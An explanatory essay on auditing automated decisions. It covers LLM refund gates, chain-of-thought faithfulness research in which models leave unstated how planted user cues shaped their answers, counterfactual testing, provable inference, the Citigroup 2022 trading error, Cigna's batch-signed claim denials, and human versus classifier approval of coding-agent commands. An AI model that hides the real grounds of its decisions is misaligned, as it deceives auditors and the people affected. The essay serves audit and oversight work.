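In most of these experiments the hint is in the user's own message, but software fetches much of a refund gate's evidence, including the order history and support notes. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the hint's location matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with material that revealed the user's leanings. The same material appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw emails, notes and browsing history from which the model had to infer them.

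Gema and colleagues counted only answers that took a stance, and only where the same model had taken no firm position without the planted material. To pass their test, the reasoning had to state the decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is stricter than requiring a mention. All 15 models did this less often when the material came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. The gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 were also less open about raw material than about summaries. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tool and message by at most 0.07.

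A language model did the scoring, and a second model from another vendor gave higher disclosure rates for all 15. The comparisons held up under both judges, so they are more reliable than any single rate. The questions concerned opinions and advice, so the figures may not carry over to refunds. Still, the models disclosed least when the material was planted where a refund gate finds most of its facts.

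*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In the refund case, a support note about a difficult customer might lead the model to examine the photo more closely and find a real problem. The stated reason, "The photo does not clearly show damage", would then be true and would have contributed to the decision, but an auditor couldn't learn from it whether difficult customers get closer scrutiny.

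A model produces its text in order, so a reason that comes after the word "deny" cannot have influenced that decision. If the shop has the model reason first, the reasoning can affect the decision, but it may not. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer, and unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut straight from the prompt to the answer. Researchers can check whether the reasoning mattered by changing it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments that did this with Claude models, by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it or paraphrasing it. If the decision stays the same after someone inserts a serious mistake, it probably did not depend on that step.

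An auditor should therefore treat the reason as a statement to check. If the model writes that the customer has had three refunds this month and the order history shows one, the decision contains a factual error, whatever its cause. If the reason refers to something the policy forbids, such as the customer's nationality, the shop has something to investigate urgently. The reason also gives the customer something specific to dispute or to fix, for example by sending a better photo. But if the auditor searches a year of reasons for the word "complaint" and finds nothing, that does not show that complaints had no influence on refunds.

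### Changing one input

To test whether complaints affect the decision, the auditor can change that part of the record and run the gate again. Suppose the denied request came with a support note, "Customer threatened to post a bad review", and the shop's policy is that complaints must not affect refunds. The auditor copies the record and changes only the note, which now reads "Customer asked about delivery times". A neutral note of similar length is better than none, because removing the note would also shorten the prompt and might suggest that the customer had never contacted the shop.

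The auditor then runs each version 200 times with the gate's usual settings, alternating between the two so that a busy server affects both equally. The results here are invented.

| Version of the note | Runs | Denials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened a bad review | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Asked about delivery times | 200 | 100 | 50% |

The difference is 30 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the auditor repeated the test, is:

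√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.045

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 9 points, so the true difference is probably between 21 and 39 points. Chance is not a plausible explanation. On this request, with this model and these settings, changing the note changes how often the gate refuses, even though only the photo appears in the logged reason.

The auditor can also estimate how often the reasons were incomplete. Suppose 12 of the 160 reasons for denial mention the threatened review. The note accounts for at least 60 of those denials, since the model denied only 100 without it. Even if all 12 mentions come from those 60, the model mentioned the review in at most 20% of the cases where the note changed the decision.

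The auditor can say that the note made a denial more likely, but not that it caused the original denial, since half of the runs without it also ended in denial. The denial rate was 80 in 100 with the note and 50 in 100 without it. Of every 80 denials with the note, then, at least 30 would have been approvals without it, and at most 50, because only 50 in 100 runs without the note end in approval. The chance that the note decided the customer's case is therefore between about 38% and 63%, and more runs would not narrow that range much. This may be enough to reopen the case, but not to tell the customer that she would have had her money without the note.

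The test also doesn't show why the note matters. The model may be penalizing complaints, or it may have learned that people who threaten bad reviews make more false claims. The shop's policy forbids both, but the remedies may differ. Testing one request also reveals little about how the gate treats others, so the auditor should repeat the comparison on a sample of several hundred recorded requests, with fewer runs of each.

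If the rates were 81% and 79%, the 2-point difference would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the true effect could be as large as 10 points. Reliably detecting a drop from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100 runs of each version. An auditor who tries 20 changes should also expect about one to look significant by chance, and should repeat any surprising result on fresh runs.

If the shop has made its gate fully repeatable at temperature zero, the same record always produces the same answer, so one run of each version shows whether the change flips the decision. But in a close case almost any change might flip it, including a different greeting. To account for this, the auditor can write many harmless variations of the customer's message and test each with both notes.

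Like replay, the test depends on the record. If the support note was never logged, nobody will think of changing it. If the vendor has withdrawn the model, the auditor can only test its successor, which may treat complaints differently.

### Proving a decision without publishing the rule

So far, the auditor has needed access to the gate. A shop may refuse this access to keep its rules secret. For example, it may deny any customer a fourth refund within 30 days, and fraudsters would stop at three if they knew the limit. But customers who don't know the rule cannot tell whether the shop applies it to everybody.

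Kroll, Huey and colleagues addressed this problem in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016) for decisions that computers now make in place of people, such as approving loans and selecting taxpayers for an audit. They propose committing to the rule in advance and later proving that each decision followed it. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* outlines the cryptographic protocol, which combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs to produce audit logs that the public can verify.

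A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Before the first decision, the shop publishes:

c = SHA-256(rule ‖ r)

Here r is a long random number that the shop keeps secret. If the hash did not include r, a fraudster could guess likely rules and compare their hashes with c. The shop can no longer change the rule unnoticed, because a different rule would not produce c.

When the shop refuses a refund, it attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which is data that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here, the statement is that the shop knows a rule and a number r that together produce c, and that this rule gives "deny" for this customer's request. To create the proof, software turns each step of the calculation into equations and commits to all the intermediate values. Random checks on those values expose a false step with near certainty. The customer learns that the shop applied the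 rule it had committed to, but not that the limit is three.

The proof does not make the rule fair or show that the refund history behind the decision was correct. The shop would need to commit to that history as well, and an auditor would have to check it against another source. But if a regulator later demands to see the rule in confidence, the shop cannot substitute one that looks fairer.

### How far proofs reach for large models

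Such a proof is a small calculation for a refund limit, but for a language model it has to cover billions of multiplications per token. In 2024, the zkLLM system could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) in under 15 minutes. Two systems from November 2026 handle larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that it produced a given response. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) built a system for open-weight models that runs on a single GPU.

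The table's zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the Sable figures from Solberg, and the FlashProve figures from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The hardware and text lengths differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress.

| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
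|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion |
| Time to make a proof | 388 seconds | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | 135 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| Time to check it | 2.4 seconds | 19 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No | Yes |

Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which is affordable for a disputed $450 refund but perhaps not for every question to a chatbot. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as answering for Sable, and about 72 times as much computing per GPU for FlashProve, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

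By default, according to Solberg, each FlashProve proof covers one token, the most probable continuation of the text before it. That would be enough for a gate that answers with the single token "allow" or "deny". However, the developers measured FlashProve on texts of 1,024 tokens, and a prompt with a refund policy, an order history and a customer's emails could easily be longer. Sable has produced proofs for texts of up to 16,384 tokens, and it covers the whole reply, including random choices made from an agreed seed. But its proofs leak information, and roughly 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

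Sable and FlashProve both prove the behaviour of a modified model. Proofs need exact arithmetic, so both systems replace the model's usual rounded calculations with integer ones. On ordinary text, the integer version's top choice differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions for Sable, and at 6.8% and 9.4% on two sets of text for FlashProve. A proof about the integer version would not cover decisions made by the original, so the shop would have to use the integer version as its gate and test that version's accuracy.

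Song's design avoids the substitution by leaving the ordinary model running and afterwards proving that randomly chosen parts of its computation were correct within rounding error. But with the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. Those settings are meant to catch a provider that saves money by using a cheaper model, and Song states that the design does not protect against small changes to the output. If a gate writes a long explanation and one decisive word, changing that word from "deny" to "allow" is a very small change, so the shop would need a separate, exact proof for that word.

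Even a perfect proof establishes less about a language model than about the rule that Kroll and colleagues had in mind. If the shop commits to a limit of three refunds, both the shop and a regulator who opens the envelope know what it has promised. But if it commits to 400 billion weights and a prompt, nobody can tell from them how the gate will treat a customer who threatens a bad review. The proof shows that the same model judged every customer, but that model may still treat complaints as grounds for refusal and leave them out of the reason it logs.

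But proofs could make the changed-input test possible for an outsider. According to Pogorelec, an evaluator currently cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get. If the shop attaches proofs to its real decisions, the auditor can write 200 variations of the customer's message, send each with both notes, and demand a proof for each of the 400 answers under the same commitment. The auditor would need variations because FlashProve proves only the most probable token, so repeating a request would add nothing. At FlashProve's speed, proving 400 requests of 1,024 tokens would take about an hour on one GPU. The shop could keep its weights secret, but it could not switch to a better-behaved model for the test.

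## Citigroup's order of May 2022: 711 warnings and no block on the total

A bank's trading limits are much simpler controls than a language model. Most compare an order with a number, so an auditor can easily find out why one blocked an order. Citigroup Global Markets Limited, Citigroup's London trading firm, had several such limits on 2 May 2022, when a trader who meant to sell 58 million dollars of European shares entered an order for 444 billion. The firm sold 1.4 billion dollars of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

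Two UK regulators investigated the order: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises markets. Together they fined the firm £61.6 million, according to the PRA, and the firm did not dispute the FCA's findings. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) trace the order through the bank's systems, in places to the second. The PRA's notice also covers four years of audits and warnings.

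### From 58 million to 444 billion

The trader worked on the Delta One desk, which sells clients derivatives that track shares and trades the shares to offset the risk. That morning, a UK bank holiday, the desk had a request to sell futures on a world share index. The trader wanted to hedge part of the European exposure by selling a basket of shares. A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader used the desk's order system, PTE, directly.

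PTE accepts the size of a basket as a dollar value or as a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so PTE created 349 share orders in 13 countries with a total value of $444 billion.

The trader checked the total, but in a field that relied on an unavailable price feed. PTE used −1 in place of the missing price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected number. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

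At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings in a single list, displayed 18 lines at a time. The list mixed 65 warnings from hard blocks, which stop an order and which the trader cannot override, with 646 from soft blocks, which the trader can dismiss. One button cancelled the whole basket, and another overrode all the soft warnings together. The window did not require the trader to scroll down before clicking the override button, and the trader clicked it without doing so.

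The FCA describes a second window, in which the trader clicked OK to give final confirmation of 291 orders worth about 196 billion dollars. The window was short and correctly showed the total, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount, so a shorter list of warnings might not have been enough to prevent the mistake. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk had closed a pop-up about a real fault in an order's price limits, explaining that traders saw it frequently.

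CitiSmart, the bank's automated trading system, began processing the orders at 08:56:40, using an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate system that tracks the desk's exposure, to check a colleague's booking. It showed a short position of 800 million dollars that was growing quickly, when the client's trade should have produced a long position of about 1.1 billion. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The bank lost 48 million dollars.

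### Two figures for the amount passed on

Some accounts put the amount that got past the bank's limits at $189 billion, and others at $196 billion. The FCA's breakdown shows that these figures come from different points on the order's route.

| Stage | Share orders | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Basket in PTE | 349 | 444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | 248 billion |
| PTE sent to CitiSmart | 291 | 196 billion |
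| CitiSmart did not accept | 7 | 7 billion |
| Selling algorithm received | 284 | 189 billion |
| CitiSmart suspended during the sale | 242 | 163 billion |
| Remained available for sale | 42 | 24.6 billion |
| Bank sold | Parts of 283 | 1.4 billion |

The PRA uses 196 billion. In its press release, the FCA uses 189 billion and credits the bank's controls with blocking 255 billion. That 255 billion includes the seven orders that CitiSmart did not accept because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday, so those orders are poor evidence that the bank's size limits worked.

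One line of the table gives 24.6 billion, but 189 billion minus 163 billion is 26 billion, a difference too large to be rounding. The gap matches the 1.4 billion already sold, so the FCA may have deducted that amount, but it doesn't explain the figure in its notice.

### Limits that were missing or too loose

Both regulators treat the missing hard block on the basket's total value as the most important gap. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the bank never extended it to the European version of PTE.

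London had only a soft block on the total, at 100 million dollars. The order triggered it, but PTE lacked the market data to calculate the total. The warning therefore read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" was the bank's term for the total). According to the PRA, the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the 711 lines to see it. Missing data had undermined both the trader's own check and the warning that should have backed it up. A safer system would block any basket whose total it cannot calculate.

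The FCA says that a hard block on the total would have prevented the incident. This is probably right, since PTE still added up the remaining orders for its final window. But a block that relied on the missing data might have failed in the same way as the soft block, and the bank would have needed to test it with the data feed switched off to find out.

PTE did have hard blocks on the order for each stock in a basket, at 2 billion dollars and 200 million shares. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about 1.3 billion dollars, so most of them passed. The intended sale would have averaged about 166,000 dollars per order. Three days later the bank cut the dollar limit to 250 million. The refund agent that split 900 dollars into two payments similarly got past a limit that applied to each payment but not to the total.

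Another hard block stopped any order larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, but only if the order went straight to the market. Orders routed through CitiSmart's algorithms had a soft block at 30% instead. The FCA found that the 95% block would have stopped every order in the basket.

CitiSmart also suspended sales of a share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. The threshold was 5% until March 2020, when staff raised it to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile. This was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed the change in the following two years. On 2 May this control suspended eight orders. If the change had had an expiry date, staff would have had to reconsider it.

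### Alerts that nobody connected with the order

Within six seconds of 08:56:40, a monitoring screen received 284 alerts, one for each order in the algorithm, all above 25 million dollars. The screen showed staff that they all came from one desk and one trader, but the alerts themselves could not stop anything.

The team that normally watched the screen was on leave and already short of staff, with a post vacant for a year. At 08:48 it had handed over to a desk that usually monitors clients' orders. That desk noticed the market fall, answered clients' questions about it, called other trading desks and searched the news for a cause, but did not act on the 284 alerts. It learned of the bank's part in the fall from a senior manager, after the trader had cancelled the order.

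Another team watched for signs of disorderly markets, using a system that received only selected alerts. Its filter removed 226 of the 234 suspension alerts the order had caused, and those 226 covered most of the order's value. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges also noticed the fall and tried to call the bank. Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident* reproduces the findings of the Helsinki exchange's disciplinary committee. The person registered as head of trading no longer held that job, and the exchange needed several calls to find someone who could explain what had happened. Citigroup argued that this person was only one of five registered contacts. The committee still found a breach and noted that the exchange, not the bank, had initiated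 the contact that led to the explanation.

### What auditors and regulators had already found

The bank's internal auditors had examined these controls repeatedly. The table lists the reports in the PRA's notice that are most relevant to the incident.

| Date | Subject | Controls rated effective | Relevant finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Delta One desk | 79% | Four of 19 controls badly designed, all 19 operating effectively |
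| August 2020 | Share trading desks in the US and UK | 66% | In Europe, nobody monitored whether overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate |
| November 2020 | Electronic Execution, the desk that provided cover in 2022 | 67% | Gaps in the testing of algorithms, but automated pre-trade checks effective |
| November 2020 | Delta One desk | 61% | Heavy use of manual processes, and only three of 31 controls automated |
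| September 2021 | Monitoring and testing of electronic trading | No percentage given | Testing teams could not show that they had tested trading controls adequately |

In their August 2020 report, the auditors warned that erroneous orders might go through and disrupt the market. The report covered other desks, but it named PTE as one of the systems, and the warning closely matches what happened 21 months later. The auditors' work was therefore substantive. Their ratings of the Delta One desk also got worse between 2018 and 2020, although the two audits tested different numbers of controls.

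The PRA criticised the bank's controls in each of its annual letters from 2019 to 2021. In August 2020 it wrote to the firms it regulates about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades, and asked them to assess themselves. Citigroup replied in March 2021, admitting weaknesses on all 11 of the PRA's points and listing 59 actions to correct them. In January 2022, three months before the mistaken order, the PRA told Citigroup that its reply had not covered how far it relied on preventive controls compared with manual ones, which the PRA's letter had explicitly raised.

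Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the issues from the internal reports before June 2022, kept the PRA informed, and had an outside consultant and its own auditors validate the progress. But the PRA concluded that Citigroup had not dealt with certain weaknesses "completely or quickly enough". The completed actions and validation reports were evidence of effort, but London still had no hard block on a basket's total.

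The bank's list of its mandatory controls was also unreliable. An outside review in 2022 found that it omitted PTE's price and volume limits and gave the wrong threshold for a control in another system, an error the bank's own annual check had missed. In a system that quotes prices to clients, traders had changed one limit about 985 times in 14 months without the approval required by bank policy, unaware that they needed it.

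### How a control can pass a test and still not control

In the 2018 audit of the Delta One desk, four of the 19 controls passed the test of operation although the auditors had found their design ineffective. Staff were correctly carrying out controls that could not work properly, so passing this test may establish little. The overall rating of 79% matches 15 out of 19, the share of controls with an effective design.

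The PRA does not list the 19 controls, so it is unclear whether the window of warnings was among them, but the window could easily have passed the same test. An auditor might have picked 25 large orders and checked that each had triggered the right warnings, that the trader had responded before the order moved on, and that hard blocks had stopped what they should. The order of 2 May would have passed all three checks. To judge the design, the auditor would have had to ask whether the window would make a busy trader notice a basket thousands of times too large, and opening it once with 711 warnings in it would have been enough to raise doubts.

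Auditors cannot sample the operation of a missing control, so it cannot fail their tests or lower the percentage of tested controls rated effective. An auditor can find such a gap by starting with a possible error, such as a number in the wrong field, and asking which control would stop it. Comparing London's limits with New York's would also have revealed the gap at Citigroup.

A control can also stop working without triggering an alert. In January 2021, Citigroup's engineers switched off some redundant checks in the system that routes orders to exchanges. A software bug switched off several others, including one that catches duplicate orders. In May the system began generating about 600 orders a second for a single share, and it produced more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem, but the bank's monitoring teams had received no alerts because the control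 that should have raised them was off. A log shows no breaches both when every order is fine and when the control is off, so for four months only a test that deliberately submitted a duplicate order would have revealed the failure.

### Sending a bad order through the whole chain

Citigroup tested each mandatory trading control only within the system that contained it. It never ran a scenario from the entry of an order to its arrival in the bank's books. For example, according to the PRA, the bank had not tested what would happen if someone overrode a soft warning by mistake and the order continued through the later systems towards an exchange.

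An end-to-end test would connect copies of those systems to a simulated exchange. With the price feed off, the tester would type 58 million into the units field, dismiss the soft warnings and let the order run. The bank would pass if nothing reached the simulated exchange, or perhaps if someone cancelled the order within a set number of seconds.

The table compares this with separate tests of each part. The middle column shows likely results, inferred from how the systems behaved on the day.

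| Part | Likely result of testing it alone | What happened on 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| Warning window | Pass: it lists every breach and waits for an answer | The trader dismissed 646 soft warnings with one click |
| Hard blocks in PTE | Pass: they stop any single order above 2 billion dollars | Smaller orders worth 196 billion went on |
| Selling algorithm | Pass: it divides each order over the day | It divided the mistaken orders in the same way |
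| Monitoring screen | Pass: it displays an alert for each large order | The covering desk did not act on 284 alerts |
| Filtered alert system | Pass: it forwards the alerts it was set to forward | The team received eight of 234 |

The last two rows depend on people, so a useful test would include those people. The bank could send the simulated alerts to the real monitoring teams without notice, on a day when one desk is covering for another, and time their response.

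Such a test finds only the errors that testers think to plant. They would have had to try stale and missing prices, duplicate orders and sales entered as purchases, and might still not have combined a missing price with an entry in the wrong field. The PRA says only that testing the whole flow could have exposed gaps between systems and would have reduced the number and seriousness of errors that reached exchanges.

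### The case for the existing controls

The bank's hard blocks stopped 56% of the basket's value, and CitiSmart later suspended most of the rest. The bank sold about 0.3% of the mistaken basket, which was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Sales were limited partly because the algorithm released each order slowly, in small pieces.

Hard limits also stop legitimate trades. In May 2018 a client wanted to move a large shareholding to Citigroup from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its limit of 20 million euros. Staff split the purchase in two and resubmitted an order for 2 million shares with no price limit, but did not notice until after the closing auction that the sale had been rejected. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the share price,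 and the bank lost 2.7 million dollars when the price fell back the next morning. The exchange's limit interrupted the trade, but most of the damage came from how the bank handled the interruption. Its monitoring system did not show that the two orders belonged together. A firm that adds hard blocks therefore needs a safe procedure for legitimate orders that hit them.

The right level for a limit is also hard to choose. The client's trade on 2 May 2022 created an exposure of about 1.1 billion dollars, so a very low cap on baskets would interrupt ordinary business. Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup gave London the same cap of 4 billion as New York. If a trader now typed 580 million instead of 58 million, the basket would still pass under that cap, and a soft block might be the only check on its total. Soft blocks therefore remain useful for errors of this size, if traders read the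 warnings. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, takes a similar position in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which makes hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks, according to CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

Some of the criticism may rely on hindsight. The disciplinary committee quoted by Finextra agreed with Citigroup that improving a control after an incident does not prove it was inadequate before. It still found a breach, because a single trader could easily make this mistake again. The New York block is stronger evidence against the bank, because Citigroup had known about the remedy and used it elsewhere for nine years.

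The bank's records were good by most standards for a runtime gate. Investigators could tell from them when each stage began, which limits had fired, how many orders each limit had stopped and who was responsible for each screen. Much of this information was on the bank's screens while the shares were being sold. The records supported penalties in several countries, including a fine of almost 13 million euros that BaFin (2024), the German regulator, imposed on Citigroup's German firm.

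After the crash, ESMA and national regulators checked how investment firms across the EU used such limits. Most firms had them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025), but practice varied and was not always robust. In the UK, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten trading firms it examined, though responsibility for them was unclear at some firms. The review relied on the firms' self-assessments, validation reports and other documents, a data request and meetings. Its description of the method does not mention testing any firm's systems with a faulty order.

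## Human approval as the gate: insurance denials and coding agents

The trader was the last person who could have stopped Citigroup's order before it left the trading desk, and dismissed the warnings with a click. Many organisations deliberately put a person in that position. Software proposes a decision, a person confirms it, and the log records a name and a time as proof that somebody used their judgement. Two cases provide unusually good evidence of what such confirmations are worth. In one, doctors signed payment denials for the US health insurer Cigna, and in the other, programmers approved the commands of a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software.

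### A doctor's signature on every denial

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a blood test for vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his employer's insurance plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that this director had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

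Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compares each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover each test or treatment, and approves the claim if it matches. According to ProPublica, mismatched claims go to a medical director, who rejects them in batches with an electronic signature. Former Cigna doctors said they saw no patient records when they signed, and one said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

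According to internal documents seen by the reporters, the company denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of roughly 75 full-time doctors over those two months.

Cigna's own records conflict on whether doctors reviewed these decisions. An auditor who sampled denial letters would have found a medical reason and a qualified doctor's signature on each, and would probably have passed them as reviewed. But Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. It presumably kept these figures to manage output, so nobody had a reason to make them look like medical review. The timing is the main evidence that the doctors signed the denials without reviewing them.

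Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but a longer review time would not have shown that the doctor had read it. The number of claims that doctors took out of a batch and approved for payment would be a better sign that they had read the files, but ProPublica doesn't report it.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, defends it as a cheap way to identify claims Cigna has a right to deny. Having a doctor read each file is worth the expense only if the list is sometimes wrong, and van Terheyden's case shows that it can be. One of Cigna's doctors upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer then read van Terheyden's medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. This case can't be used to estimate how often the list is wrong, because reporters chose it. Appeals can't be used either, because Cigna itself expected only 5% of patients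 to appeal a PxDx denial.

Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, that its doctors do not reject claims without examining them, and that nobody loses care, since the reviews happen after treatment. According to PBS, Cigna also says that a denial should cost patients nothing extra if they use providers in its network. But when Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it acknowledged in its own presentation a potential for higher out-of-pocket costs. It estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save 2.4 million dollars, and it added the test.

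### What the court assumed and what it found

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed on 31 March in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, let part of their case continue. At this stage the judge, Dale Drozd, had to take the patients' allegations as true and decide whether they described a breach of the law.

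The patients said their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that it had kept the promise, because doctors were the ones using PxDx. Judge Drozd held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He added that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. Edelman's work on employment cases suggested that judges often treat a formal procedure as proof of compliance, but Drozd did not do so here.

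The court made one factual finding, that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that these three plaintiffs had no such letters. The plaintiffs offered no evidence against this. As in Zhao's email case, a missing record proves something only if the file that should contain it is complete, and here the assurance that it was complete came from Cigna, the company being sued. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no independent record to show it.

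Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, lost his state-law claim because he had sued too late. The court based that finding partly on his own complaint, which mentioned a 2016 letter that named PxDx. A month after the ruling, Cigna (2025) denied in its answer to the complaint that it had sent him that letter.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Cigna has used PxDx to decide whether some services were medically necessary | Cigna admits it, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" |
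| Doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months, at 1.2 seconds each | ProPublica reported it from internal documents, the plaintiffs allege it, and Cigna denies the allegation |
| PxDx did not handle three plaintiffs' claims | The court found this on Cigna's evidence |
| A doctor's click on an algorithm's decision does not satisfy the plan | The court ruled this, assuming that the allegations are true |
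| Cigna's doctors did not review the claims they signed | The plaintiffs allege it, and no court has decided |

The court dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. It let the plaintiffs proceed with a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and a claim under California's law on unfair business practices.

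In August 2026 a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed one more plaintiff, leaving two. Later that month, both sides were still gathering evidence and asked for more time in another *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Their arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action were due by February 2027. The *Scheduling Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California set a jury trial for 30 November 2027, though further extensions could move it.

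### What the law asks of the doctor

California's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. Federal law on employee benefits overrides many state rules of this kind. Drozd held that it does not override this one, because the California rule regulates insurance, so patients in employers' insured plans can rely on it.

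According to ProPublica, many other states also require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Maryland's law on group plans requires these doctors to evaluate each case objectively and flexibly. The state's insurance regulator told the reporters that a doctor who was "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying.

Rules like these require judgement about an individual patient. A signature identifies who is responsible for the decision, but to prove compliance, an insurer also needs evidence that the doctor had the patient's file and could have decided differently.

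### Requests that almost everyone approves

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the difference may not be a real rise.

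Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. These commands run without human approval, and the approval rate doesn't count them.

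The approval rate alone cannot show whether people are careless. Suppose that a share p of requests is dangerous, and that a reviewer refuses a share c of the dangerous requests and a share f of the harmless ones. Then:

share refused = p × c + (1 − p) × f

If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a reviewer who refuses all ten and 20 harmless ones approves 97% of requests, and so does a reviewer who refuses 30 harmless requests and approves all ten dangerous ones. An auditor can get the approval rate from the log, but not the share of requests that were dangerous or the shares of dangerous and harmless requests that the reviewer refused.

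Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people do engage with some questions. But like the 97% approval rate for individual requests, the higher rejection rate doesn't show how carefully people review, because users may have more reasons to dislike a plan.

A seeded test measures c directly, as the share of planted dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses.

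### 1,053 testers and one planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the answers with the decisions of auto mode, in which a classifier (a language model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) takes the user's place.

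The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. These figures are consistent, and the other cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
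|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Sampling error is small, at about two percentage points either way for the human rate. The table also shows that these reviewers would have added little as a second check. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

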